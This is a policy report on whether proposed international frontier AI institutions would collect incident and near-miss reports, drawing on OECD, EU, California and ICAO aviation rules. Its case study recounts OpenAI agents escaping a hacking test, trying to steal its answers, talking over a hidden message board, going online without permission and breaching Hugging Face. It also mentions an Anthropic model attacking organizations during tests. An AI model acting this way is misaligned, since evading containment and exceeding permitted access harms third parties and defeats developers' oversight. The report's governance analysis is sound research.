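# Incident monitoring in academic designs for international frontier AI institutions

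## What an incident-monitoring function consists of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whose abilities could endanger public safety. A few companies build them, and people in most of the world use them. Since 2023, researchers and think tanks have proposed international institutions to govern these models: expert commissions, standard-setting organizations, treaty bodies, and agencies patterned on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Most designs include some way to check on developers, but the institution would not necessarily find out when a model had caused damage or nearly done so.

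An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm or a serious breach of security or control. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and the patient takes it, that is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the error first, it is a near miss. Incident monitoring means collecting, checking and analysing reports of both, and sharing the lessons.

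Official definitions tend to be narrower. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition adopted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. An event counts as an AI incident if it leads to injury or harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". Under this definition, a model that escapes its test environment but damages nothing is at most a hazard, although a government worried about losing control of such systems would want to know about it.

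The function would also track events abroad, because the same model runs in many countries at once and a fault that surfaces in one may also exist in the others. Perset and colleagues expect shared reports to help governments and firms prevent repeats of harms first seen elsewhere, and they urge countries to align their reporting early because doing so later would be costly. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue from the American side that the European Union's AI Office will soon receive information that matters to public safety in the United States, and that the EU's AI Act already permits sharing with countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

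AI incidents sometimes occur outside the developer's home country. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from the American company OpenAI took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts on it. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

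Incident monitoring differs from compliance monitoring, which means checking whether states or firms follow agreed rules, even when nothing has gone wrong. The IAEA does some of each. Its inspectors monitor compliance when they check that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and this work can be useful even if they never find a violation. But a state that follows every rule can still have a reactor accident, which it would report to the agency under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The two jobs overlap, since an inspection may reveal an accident that nobody reported.

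### Six questions for every proposal

An institution that is supposed to monitor incidents needs more than a sentence in its mandate. Six questions bring out how much more its designers have supplied:

1. Do they name incident collection as one of its tasks?
2. Who must report?
3. What triggers a report, and do near misses count?
4. What must the report contain?
5. By when must it arrive, and what follow-up comes after it?
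6. What does the institution do with the information?

The list above stays close to current research. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews the literature and identifies seven dimensions of a reporting system: its policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk has materialized, how authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. It then examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The list above includes enforcement and anonymity under its second question, on who must report.

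Most existing rules place the duty to report incidents on the companies that develop, provide or deploy AI systems, which makes sense because those companies hold the logs. But reports from companies alone are not enough, because some harms are visible only to the people who suffer them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

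The rules differ most on the third question. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm done: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". It covers certain harms and one other kind of event, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt.

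Whether incident reporting should cover near misses is disputed. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, want mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity. The objection is the workload for companies and for the officials who have to read their reports. Sidhu and colleagues counter that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. They also point out that mature high-risk industries build near-miss reporting into their detection systems, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The case for reporting near misses looks even stronger for frontier models, because nobody wants to wait for the most feared outcomes to happen before learning from them, which leaves near misses as the evidence.

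What should a report contain? The OECD's answer is a list of 29 criteria. Its staff began with 88, drawn from four existing sources: the OECD's own scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal of product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor, and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept a criterion if it appeared in at least three of the four or added an essential detail. The criteria fall into eight groups:

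- incident metadata, such as the date and title
- details of the harm
- people and planet, including who was affected
- economic context
- data and input
- the AI model
- the system's task and output
- other information, such as actions taken in response

Only seven of the framework's 29 criteria are mandatory. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a post introducing the framework, lists four of them: a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident. A short mandatory list suits a scheme meant to take reports from anyone, since most members of the public could describe a harm but not a model's training data. The framework deliberately covers only reporting and gives no guidance on what a developer or government should do next.

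Sidhu and colleagues start from what a reporter can know in the first days. They would have an initial report identify the system, describe how it was being used, name the core types of harm, estimate their size roughly, and list suspected causes. Detailed technical information and a full causal analysis can follow later if they are needed. This is the second of five principles that they propose for incident reports:

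- **Iterative.** Each report is marked as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body assigns a number that links the series.
- **Pragmatic.** The first report asks only for what the reporter can reasonably provide.
- **Epistemically transparent.** Reporters mark their answers as known, estimated or unknown.
- **Unambiguous.** Precise wording replaces vague prompts; a form might list data, model, usage and governance failures instead of asking for the "likely causality".
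- **Analysable.** Reports come in machine-readable form, so that analysts can classify and compare them.

The monitoring guidance includes a template based on these principles, but it was written for systems already in use, which limits the template's usefulness for frontier AI. The options for intended use include hiring, medical diagnosis and content moderation. The list of harms includes physical and financial harm, discrimination and damage to reputation, but not security breaches or loss of control. A company reporting that an unreleased model had broken out of a test would often have to select "other".

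The fifth question is how soon incidents must be reported. Laws and voluntary codes already set deadlines. Article 73 of the AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. California allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Short deadlines can make reports less complete and take effort away from stopping the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when rapid reporting would interfere with the response, a brief notice should come first and a thorough report after the event is over.

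Sidhu and colleagues distinguish the analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across many incidents, which looks for recurring causes and emerging risks. Analysis across incidents requires reports that use common categories. Both are useful only if the results reach someone who can act on them, and Arnold and Llerena criticize some American state laws for restricting the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of AI.

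### Four levels of detail

The number of questions a proposal answers gives it a rough grade, on a scale devised for this report.

| Level | What the authors provide |
|---|---|
| Absent | They do not name incident collection as a task |
| Named only | They name the task and answer at most one of the other five questions |
| Partly specified | They name the task and answer two or three of the others |
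| Specified | They name the task and answer four or all five of the others |

An answer counts if someone could draft rules from it. "Developers report to their national regulator within ten days" would count for two questions, while "timely information-sharing" would count for none. The grade "named only" allows one further answer because proposals for collecting incidents usually include a phrase about the purpose. Grades measure only detail, so a well-specified function can still be a bad one, as a real case from 2026 shows.

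### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking skill, and the agents were trying to steal its answers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw the first signs in late May, when it noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face by the weekend of 11 and 12 July.

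Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system and said that it did not know which model was behind it and had informed law enforcement. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to investigate internally, and the next day it connected its agents to the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the breach.

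So for several days the victim didn't know the source of the harm, which was recorded in the logs of a developer that didn't know any harm had occurred. Requiring only one of the companies to report would have produced an incomplete report. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor didn't identify the source either, because it gathers its cases from news media. Its entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI came forward, and describes the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent.

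The account of what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June comes largely from OpenAI. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. At OpenAI's request, they studied only a limited period ending on 13 July, before the security alert. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the failure.

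No American law clearly required OpenAI to report any of this. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require physical injury or harm on a very large scale, and the fourth concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena find each of the fourth category's conditions arguable. The agents got around their developer's restrictions, but it was unclear from what was public in July whether they had deceived anyone. The test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, which points towards a duty to report. The hardest condition to meet is that the event must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A deputy director of California's emergency office, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

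The position in Europe is less settled. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and a code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. But The Next Web notes that the duty applies once a model is on the market. The Act also exempts research. OpenAI says that an internal research model, never released, was chiefly responsible, but the duty may still apply because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as a pre-release model, also took part. The Commission sent OpenAI a request for information in October and was still assessing the reply in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A formal investigation could follow within weeks. Anthropic,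 a rival developer whose model attacked three organizations during tests, received a similar request.

California's law would count as "specified" on the scale above. It names the task, the companies that must report, the triggering events and the deadline, and it requires a date and a brief summary. It still produced no report on the Hugging Face breach, because its reporting threshold was too high. If near misses had counted, an event in late May would have been reportable, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

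### Where incident work sits among the proposals

The best map of the early proposals is a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), *International AI Institutions*. It covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them by function into seven models:

1. scientific consensus-building
2. political consensus-building and norm-setting
3. coordination of policy and regulation
4. enforcement of standards or restrictions
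5. stabilization and emergency response
6. international joint research
7. distribution of benefits and access

Maas and Villalobos place incident work in the fifth model, which includes assessing weaknesses that could lead to accidents, giving early warning of incidents and emergencies, and coordinating the response. They found few proposals of this type, and expected critics to object that an international body would react too slowly once a dangerous system was in use. They found far more proposals for the fourth model, which covers compliance monitoring, including many calls for an "IAEA for AI".

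However, the review sorts proposals by main purpose, so a search confined to the fifth model would miss incident functions that appear under other headings. The review places a proposed global incident database under scientific consensus-building, because the proposal was for an observatory that would supply governments with facts. It places an agency that would give early notice of emergencies under enforcement, because that agency's main job would be to police red lines.

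## The Commission on Frontier AI and the Advanced AI Governance Organization

In July 2023, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and six universities proposed four international bodies for AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). One, the Commission on Frontier AI, would bring experts together to assess the evidence. Another, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards and might check that countries follow them. The review by Maas and Villalobos, *International AI Institutions*, lists the Commission under scientific consensus-building and the Governance Organization under both policy coordination and enforcement.

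Ho and colleagues first ask which functions might need to be performed internationally, then group those functions into organizations. So if they saw incident collection as international work, it should appear among their eight functions.

| Function | What it involves | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct or support AI safety research | Ways to reduce misuse and accidents | AI Safety Project |
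| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | A shared international understanding of both | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | Building cutting-edge systems | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Distribute and enable access to AI | Access to systems, education, infrastructure | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Set safety norms and standards | Guidelines for developing, deploying and regulating AI | Governance Organization |
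| Support implementation of standards | Help for those applying the guidelines | Governance Organization |
| Monitor compliance | Audits, evaluations, certificates and licences | Governance Organization |
| Control AI inputs | Managing or monitoring models, computing power and data | Governance Organization |

The list does not include incident collection, although accidents are one of the main reasons *International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives for wanting international institutions. The paper predicts growing incentives to use AI where accidents could have serious global consequences. It also argues that national rules may fail to protect even the country that passes them, because AI products and their effects cross borders. Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), warns that advanced systems may fail in ways that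 are hard to anticipate. It proposes agreement about the threats, international standards, safety research and compliance monitoring as remedies.

The listed function closest to incident monitoring is "monitor compliance", but the paper proposes it for a different purpose. The paper rates each function against four objectives, and gives compliance monitoring a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk but only a "maybe" for ensuring safe development and use. The main concern is that governments competing over AI will undercut each other's rules, so each needs some assurance that the others are keeping their promises.

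### What the Commission would know

The Commission would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Its experts would cover topics such as AI's potential for sustainable development, the effects of regulation on innovation, and capabilities with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Their reports could inform policy without prescribing it.

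Ho and colleagues give the Commission no power to request records from developers, and developers would have no duty to send them. The Commission would rely on research, and Ho and colleagues admit that research on the risks of advanced AI is scarce. For comparison, they note that 234 scientists drew on 14,000 papers to write what was then the most recent IPCC assessment. They propose ways to encourage more research, including conferences, workshops, research agendas and a common conceptual framework. But companies hold much of the missing evidence about incidents, and these measures would not get them to release it.

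Some other designs for a scientific panel go further. According to *International AI Institutions*, Bak-Coleman and others wanted a panel on information technology with enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data, because restricted access already hinders research into digital technologies. Kemp and others proposed an AI panel that would make broad assessments every three years and quicker ones on special issues. A panel with both features could at least look into a serious incident soon after it became public. The Commission has neither, though its designers suspect that the pace of AI may call for nimbler, less formal advisory panels.

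The Commission's members would probably hear about some incidents anyway. They are meant to be experts working at the cutting edge of the technology, who may well know what has gone wrong at the leading companies. But an expert with a duty of confidentiality to an employer could not put that knowledge in a public report.

### Three degrees of monitoring

The Governance Organization would have more reach than the Commission. Its members could be governments alone or could include companies and civil society. Ho and colleagues define its compliance monitoring as auditing or evaluating, and granting certificates or licences, with the aim of upholding international rules. The definition does not provide for companies reporting their own incidents.

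"International Institutions for Advanced AI" describes three degrees of monitoring, from least to most intrusive. It doesn't list what a developer would hand over at each, but the works it cites and later papers by some of its authors provide much of that detail.

The lightest degree is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For AI, the authors point to proposals for registering training runs. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, which can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, give an idea of what a developer might disclose about a current or planned run:

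- the model's architecture
- the computing power used
- how the developer collects and filters the data
- the training objectives and techniques

The Governance Organization would learn from a register like this who was building large models, but it would learn little about harm, because developers would file most entries before the model was in use.

A more intrusive approach is to review governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping already check that countries have adopted good regulations and, in some cases, that they enforce them. Under this approach, a developer would send its documents to its national regulator and nothing directly to the Governance Organization. International reviewers might see a few of the documents when they tested enforcement. Robert Trager, one of the eleven authors,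 developed the approach further the same year in a proposal for an organization that certifies states.

Reviews of this kind could support incident monitoring if the international standard required every country to run a reporting scheme. Reviewers could then check that the scheme existed and that companies used it. Ho and colleagues don't suggest such a requirement. Even with one, somebody would have to pass the lessons of an incident on to other countries.

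The most intrusive degree is the detection and inspection of large data centres, which the authors compare in part to the IAEA's safeguards. They are cautious here, and write only that "some observers have asked" whether AI needs this much oversight. Among the works they cite is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which sets out a technical scheme for inspections:

1. Chips used for training occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
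2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the developer supplies a hash of the matching transcript, a short code that identifies the file without disclosing its contents.
4. The two sides verify together that the training in the transcript would have produced the saved weights.
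5. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The developer would therefore disclose very little, but inspectors could still learn how much computing power went into a model, whether the data included code for cyberattacks, and whether the model exceeded an agreed score on a test of its abilities. They would not learn what happened to the model after training. Shavit acknowledges that once a model exists, people could copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, but he leaves that problem aside.

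Inspections are also hard to negotiate. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become more difficult as monitoring becomes more intrusive, and they cite the failed negotiations over verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. They do not consider incident reports, but this difficulty seems a good argument for them, because reporting an incident is less intrusive than opening data centres to foreign inspectors. Governments would still want to withhold some reports on security grounds, but they would have less to fear from describing an accident than from being searched.

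At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Trager proposed an international reporting regime for AI developers and compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024). The regime was again aimed at compliance. It would help catch attempts to avoid domestic regulation, such as splitting a training run between providers in several countries. Providers would report only metadata where possible, to protect customers' confidentiality. Metadata would suit a search for hidden training runs, but would rarely be enough to explain why a model had caused harm.

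### The passages closest to incident monitoring

Elsewhere in the paper, Ho and colleagues come nearer to the subject three times, twice in footnotes.

One footnote lists protocols that could make AI development safer, including "post-deployment monitoring to identify and respond to unforeseen risks". Developers would do this monitoring, but the paper doesn't propose that they send the results to anyone. It cites *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper on national regulation from the same month that shares five of its authors, nearly half the total. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends incident reporting to national governments, which the international design leaves out. Regulators could require companies to report accidents above a certain level of severity, and could make a licence to develop frontier models depend on keeping a register of safety incidents.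 Developers would also create channels for incident reports and use the reports to update their risk assessments after release.

The Frontier AI Collaborative, a proposed public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI, comes closest to having a monitoring role. Ho and colleagues suggest that it could use its own technology for protective purposes, such as fixing security flaws in critical infrastructure, countering disinformation and "identifying misuse or failures of deployed systems". Unlike company reports, an independent detector could reveal failures that the developer had missed. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI missed the failure for several days. But Ho and colleagues do not explain which systems the Collaborative could observe, how it would get access to another company's logs, or whom it would notify. They present this protective role as speculative and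 warn that an AI system capable of it could pose an exceptional risk of misuse.

The remaining footnote is about the AI Safety Project, a large research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Its possible research topics include monitoring and "accident-response". The Project would have access to leading developers' models through agreements with them, and engineers who could work out why a system had failed. According to the paper, it would pair naturally with the Commission. A merged body could probably investigate incidents well, but someone would have to report them to it, because access to a model does not include access to the records of what the model has done.

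The paper's conclusion does not mention incidents either, so all four institutions get the grade "absent". The case for raising the Collaborative to "named only" is weak, because the paper includes spotting failures as one possible use of the Collaborative's technology but never makes it a task of the institution.

### Does the authors' defence succeed?

Ho and colleagues could answer complaints about vagueness by noting that they call their institutions "idealized models" and leave open whether new or existing organizations should fill the roles. They accept that another grouping of functions might work better and that their list is not exhaustive. In a summary of the same title (Ho, 2023), the lead author adds that people still need to examine how to design such institutions in practice.

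This is a fair answer for most of the missing detail. Nobody should expect a paper that covers four institutions in a few pages each to set a ten-day deadline or draft a reporting form. Leaving the host organization open also weakens a common objection to such proposals, because the functions that Ho and colleagues describe could go to existing bodies. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, argue that ambitious new institutions do not fit current geopolitics, and would rather strengthen existing ones.

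Incident collection would fit in the paper's list of institutional functions, but the list omits it. The list does include registering training runs and inspecting data centres, which are more detailed matters than whether an institution should receive reports of accidents. The paper says the list is not exhaustive but does not explain this omission.

A better defence would be that incident reports belong with national regulators. Nine months later, Kolt and colleagues, who included two of the eleven authors, described how this could work. Developers would report near misses as well as incidents involving death or serious injury, damage to critical infrastructure, environmental harm, cybersecurity or other concrete harms. Their records would cover who was involved, what caused the incident and how the developer responded. The reports would go to government bodies, independent experts and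 developers that also contributed reports.

To address companies' fears, an incident report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods and data. Competitors could receive a version without the developer's name, while governments that can keep information secure would see the full version. Laws could also shield companies from liability that arises from taking part. Kolt and colleagues leave the timing of reports open, but they answer the other questions well enough that their scheme would be graded "specified" if it were an international design.

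Ho and colleagues' own argument about accidents that cross borders counts against leaving incidents to national governments. A regulator that receives an excellent incident report has no duty to warn its counterpart abroad. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), which Trager also co-wrote, compared nine areas of AI policy on effects across borders, companies' opportunities to move to laxer countries, differences in governments' capacity, and the need for national systems to work together. It found strong benefits from international governance in five areas, including incident monitoring.

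The 2023 design would need few changes to include incident monitoring. The Governance Organization could set a standard requiring countries to collect reports like those in Kolt's scheme and to forward any that matter to other countries. The Commission could then analyse the forwarded reports, which would give its experts some of the evidence they lack.

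## An organization that certifies states: the International AI Organization

A month after Ho and colleagues sketched their four institutions, three of the same researchers helped plan a single one in much more detail. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify states that regulate AI to an international standard. The IAIO would not certify companies, which would answer to their own governments.

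The authors call this jurisdictional certification and borrow it from bodies that already audit governments, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation. ICAO's rules also oblige states to tell one another about air accidents, so one might expect an IAIO modelled on ICAO to collect reports of AI incidents.

The plan covers civilian AI, meaning all AI except systems that states build for sensitive purposes such as war and intelligence. Trager and colleagues start with civilian AI because companies build most of the leading models and arms control tends to be slow.

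### From standards to trade limits

The system would grow in stages:

1. National regulators start to license AI developers, and lawmakers make developers liable for harm. Countries that are ahead help others to set up similar agencies.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with regulators and companies.
3. The IAIO certifies each state whose laws contain the standards and whose authorities can enforce them.
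4. Certified states ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified state.
5. They can also stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone, but a country without its certificate would lose access to large markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration can already bar a country's airlines in a similar way if the country's safety oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Trager, Kreps and Harack's short summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major states could begin, and that their trade policies would give others a reason to join.

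Certification could require a state to enact the trade bans. International agreements often suffer because each member hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. If every member has already written the bans into its own law, punishment becomes the default, and a government has to make a political effort to prevent it. However, if one large market left, others could follow one after another, or the remaining members could drop the requirement.

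Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. The bans would also have to satisfy World Trade Organization law. Trager and colleagues think the bans could do so under the exceptions for safety and security, as long as they reduce the risks from AI and no less restrictive measure is reasonably available.

### What the three licences would reveal

The plan is compatible with many standards. Trager and colleagues sketch one version, in which every certified state would issue three kinds of licence.

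| Licence | Example threshold | What the applicant or holder discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations of training compute | Training procedures, training data, computing hardware and other details of the project |
| AI company | Training with more than a set amount of compute (no figure given) | Security of its systems, how it follows guidance on sharing models, and past compliance with the rules |
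| Data centre | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | All such chips bought from manufacturers, and customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes |

An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition, and 10²⁴ is a trillion trillion of them. The paper expects regulators to adjust this number over time, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

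The model licence would require the most detail. Before creating a system, a developer would send its national regulator a "model card", a summary of the training procedures and data, and would name the hardware it planned to use. The developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks the system could pose. The regulator could check that the training took place on the declared hardware, and the paper cites Shavit's inspection scheme for this.

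Most of this information would arrive before anything could have gone wrong. Applicants for the company licence would document their past compliance, but that is not a record of accidents. The model licence would continue to apply after release. Regulators would control access to the finished model and could require measures against unauthorized copying or forbidden kinds of retraining, but the sketch includes no requirement for developers to tell anyone when those measures fail.

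The data centre's duty to report on customers comes closest to continuous monitoring. It would help regulators notice training runs split between providers and might give early warning of misuse. But a data centre may know who is renting its chips without knowing what the model running on them did. The proposal also leaves "high-risk" undefined and includes no duty for data centres to report harm.

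Very little of the companies' information would leave the country. A state seeking a certificate would give the IAIO information about its regulations. The IAIO might also track where AI chips are and who owns them, much as the IAEA helps track nuclear material. This too would be compliance monitoring, since a list of chips would help the IAIO judge whether states were keeping to the standards.

### "Emerging AI risks"

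Only one sentence in the plan comes close to describing an incident monitoring function. Trager and colleagues write that the IAIO "could also collect and share information about emerging AI risks" and assist regulators, as ICAO and the UN shipping agency do.

This earns the grade "absent" because an organization can learn a great deal about risks from research papers and model tests without hearing of a single incident. The word "could" makes even learning about risks optional. The best argument for a higher grade is the comparison with ICAO, whose information includes accident reports, but readers would have to know that already, because the plan describes ICAO mainly as a body that sets standards and audits states. A generous reading would raise the grade only to "named only", since the sentence leaves at least four of the other five questions unanswered.

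The omission is surprising because accidents are important to the paper's case. The paper warns that AI accidents could immediately harm people around the world. It adds that one major failure anywhere could frighten investors and turn the public against the technology, as happened to nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

The IAIO proposal even uses accident figures as evidence that certifying states works. Civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft presumably account for some of the improvement. For the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, the proposal gives only a measure of compliance: 76% of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. It notes in a footnote that trends in money laundering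 itself are hard to assess. Without incident reports, an IAIO could likewise count the states that met its standards, but it would struggle to show that the standards had made AI any safer.

### Why companies' data would stay at home

Trager and colleagues would leave companies to national regulators mainly because they fear leaks. Checking the safety of a frontier model may require deep access to how its developer built it. They worry that an international body's staff could learn about algorithms, data techniques or training settings and pass them on, or that someone could copy the data the body stored. Some states might join to obtain such secrets, as some scholars believe happened at the IAEA. Under the plan, national agencies would serve as a "firewall" between companies and the IAIO.

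The authors admit that the firewall has gaps, because the IAIO's staff need to understand the technology to write good standards. If a developer found an algorithm that did the same work with a tenth of the computing power, the threshold for the model licence should come down, but explaining why could reveal the discovery. A state could recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons, but this might persuade fewer governments. Alternatively, the IAIO could follow the IAEA's approach to national intelligence by limiting access to a small number of staff, having them sign non-disclosure agreements, and punishing leaks. The authors expect that states would still withhold some information.

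The firewall argument is much weaker for incident reports than for model inspections. A report has to explain what a model did and who was harmed, but as Kolt's scheme shows, it can leave out the architecture, training methods and data. One concern still applies to incident reports. Dangerous information in the IAIO proposal includes "specific ways AI systems could be used to cause harm", and a full account of a misuse case might teach others to repeat it. But national agencies could remove the dangerous details before sending a report abroad, or the IAIO could restrict who reads it.

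The IAIO would look inside companies only if a state asked it to monitor firms on the state's behalf. This would suit small or poor countries that cannot afford an expert regulator. The IAIO would do the technical work, and the state would impose any penalties. An outside inspector saves money and also has more credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, illustrated this by saying that a sign announcing that a building's owner had inspected the lift would not reassure many people.

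The optional service would do little for incident monitoring. Trager and colleagues expect large industrial states such as the United States and China to run their own agencies, so the IAIO would monitor companies most closely in countries with little frontier development. Its work there would be checking compliance, and it might find an incident only by chance. Trager and colleagues mention that leading states could press others to accept monitoring as a condition of trade, but they expect this to be controversial.

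### How aviation reports accidents

The IAIO would copy ICAO's audits but not its accident reporting, which is governed by *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under the annex, an event is an accident if someone is killed or seriously injured, or if the aircraft suffers major damage or goes missing. A "serious incident" is an event with a high probability of an accident, called a near miss in this report. According to the annex, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

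Suppose that a large jet crashes abroad. Its registration, airline, design and manufacture may each involve a different country. The process then runs as follows:

1. The country where the jet crashed notifies the other countries and ICAO as quickly as it can.
2. Those countries send back what they know about the aircraft and crew. Each may appoint a representative to take part in the investigation.
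3. The country where the jet crashed investigates, or delegates the work to another country or a regional body. The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator.
4. Within 30 days, the investigators send a preliminary report to ICAO and the countries involved.
5. The other countries get 30 days to comment on a draft of the final report, or 60 if they ask for more time.
6. The investigators publish the final report, within 12 months if possible. If they need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary of the crash.
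7. They send ICAO a data report, which puts the findings into standard categories.

The first notification is short. The annex lists 13 items, including the aircraft's model and serial number, the time and place, the number of dead and injured, any dangerous goods on board, and a contact for the investigators. Countries must not wait for missing details before sending it. *Annex 13 Reporting Obligations* (Mistos, 2024), a set of ICAO training slides, gives a sample in which most entries are a few words long, such as the description of the crash site as "mountainous area, difficult access, perpetual snow".

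ICAO seldom takes part in the investigations. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the organization does so only when the responsible state asks, usually as an observer or to clarify the rules. Its regular job is to keep the records. The first notification opens an entry in a database called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting), and later reports update the entry. According to Mistos, the database holds over 42,000 records going back to 1970.

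The records are useful because they share a vocabulary. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, lists the contents of a data report: the class of event, the date and place, the aircraft's maker and model, the phase of flight, and codes for the type of event. An analyst could therefore find all the cases in which a certain model left the runway while landing, even if a dozen countries had investigated them.

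ICAO limits its workload by aircraft weight. Countries must notify it of events involving aircraft above 2,250 kg and all turbojet aeroplanes. They must also send data reports on accidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kg, but on incidents only if the aircraft is above 5,700 kg.

The annex also tries to make honesty less risky. The only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and it must be separate from any legal proceedings over blame. A state may also mark its preliminary report as confidential, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

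The system developed over decades. The first version, which ICAO adopted in 1951, covered accidents. Rules on exchanging information about incidents came into use in 1973, and rules on notifying and investigating serious incidents followed in 1994. The requirement for an independent investigating authority dates from 2016, and since 26 November 2026 the annex has also covered certain remotely piloted aircraft. An AI scheme could also start with a short list of serious harms and expand gradually, although it would probably need to cover near misses in less than 40 years.

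### What an equivalent duty could say

The IAIO could make incident reporting one of the standards that a state must meet to be certified. The following draft illustrates such a standard by adapting the aviation rules to AI. Trager and colleagues do not propose anything like it.

1. Each certified state sets up an incident authority that is independent of its AI regulator and of AI companies.
2. Licensed developers and data centres report to the authority when a model above the licensing threshold causes serious harm or a serious breach of security or control. They also report events that had a high probability of either.
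3. Victims may report too, even if they cannot tell which model was responsible.
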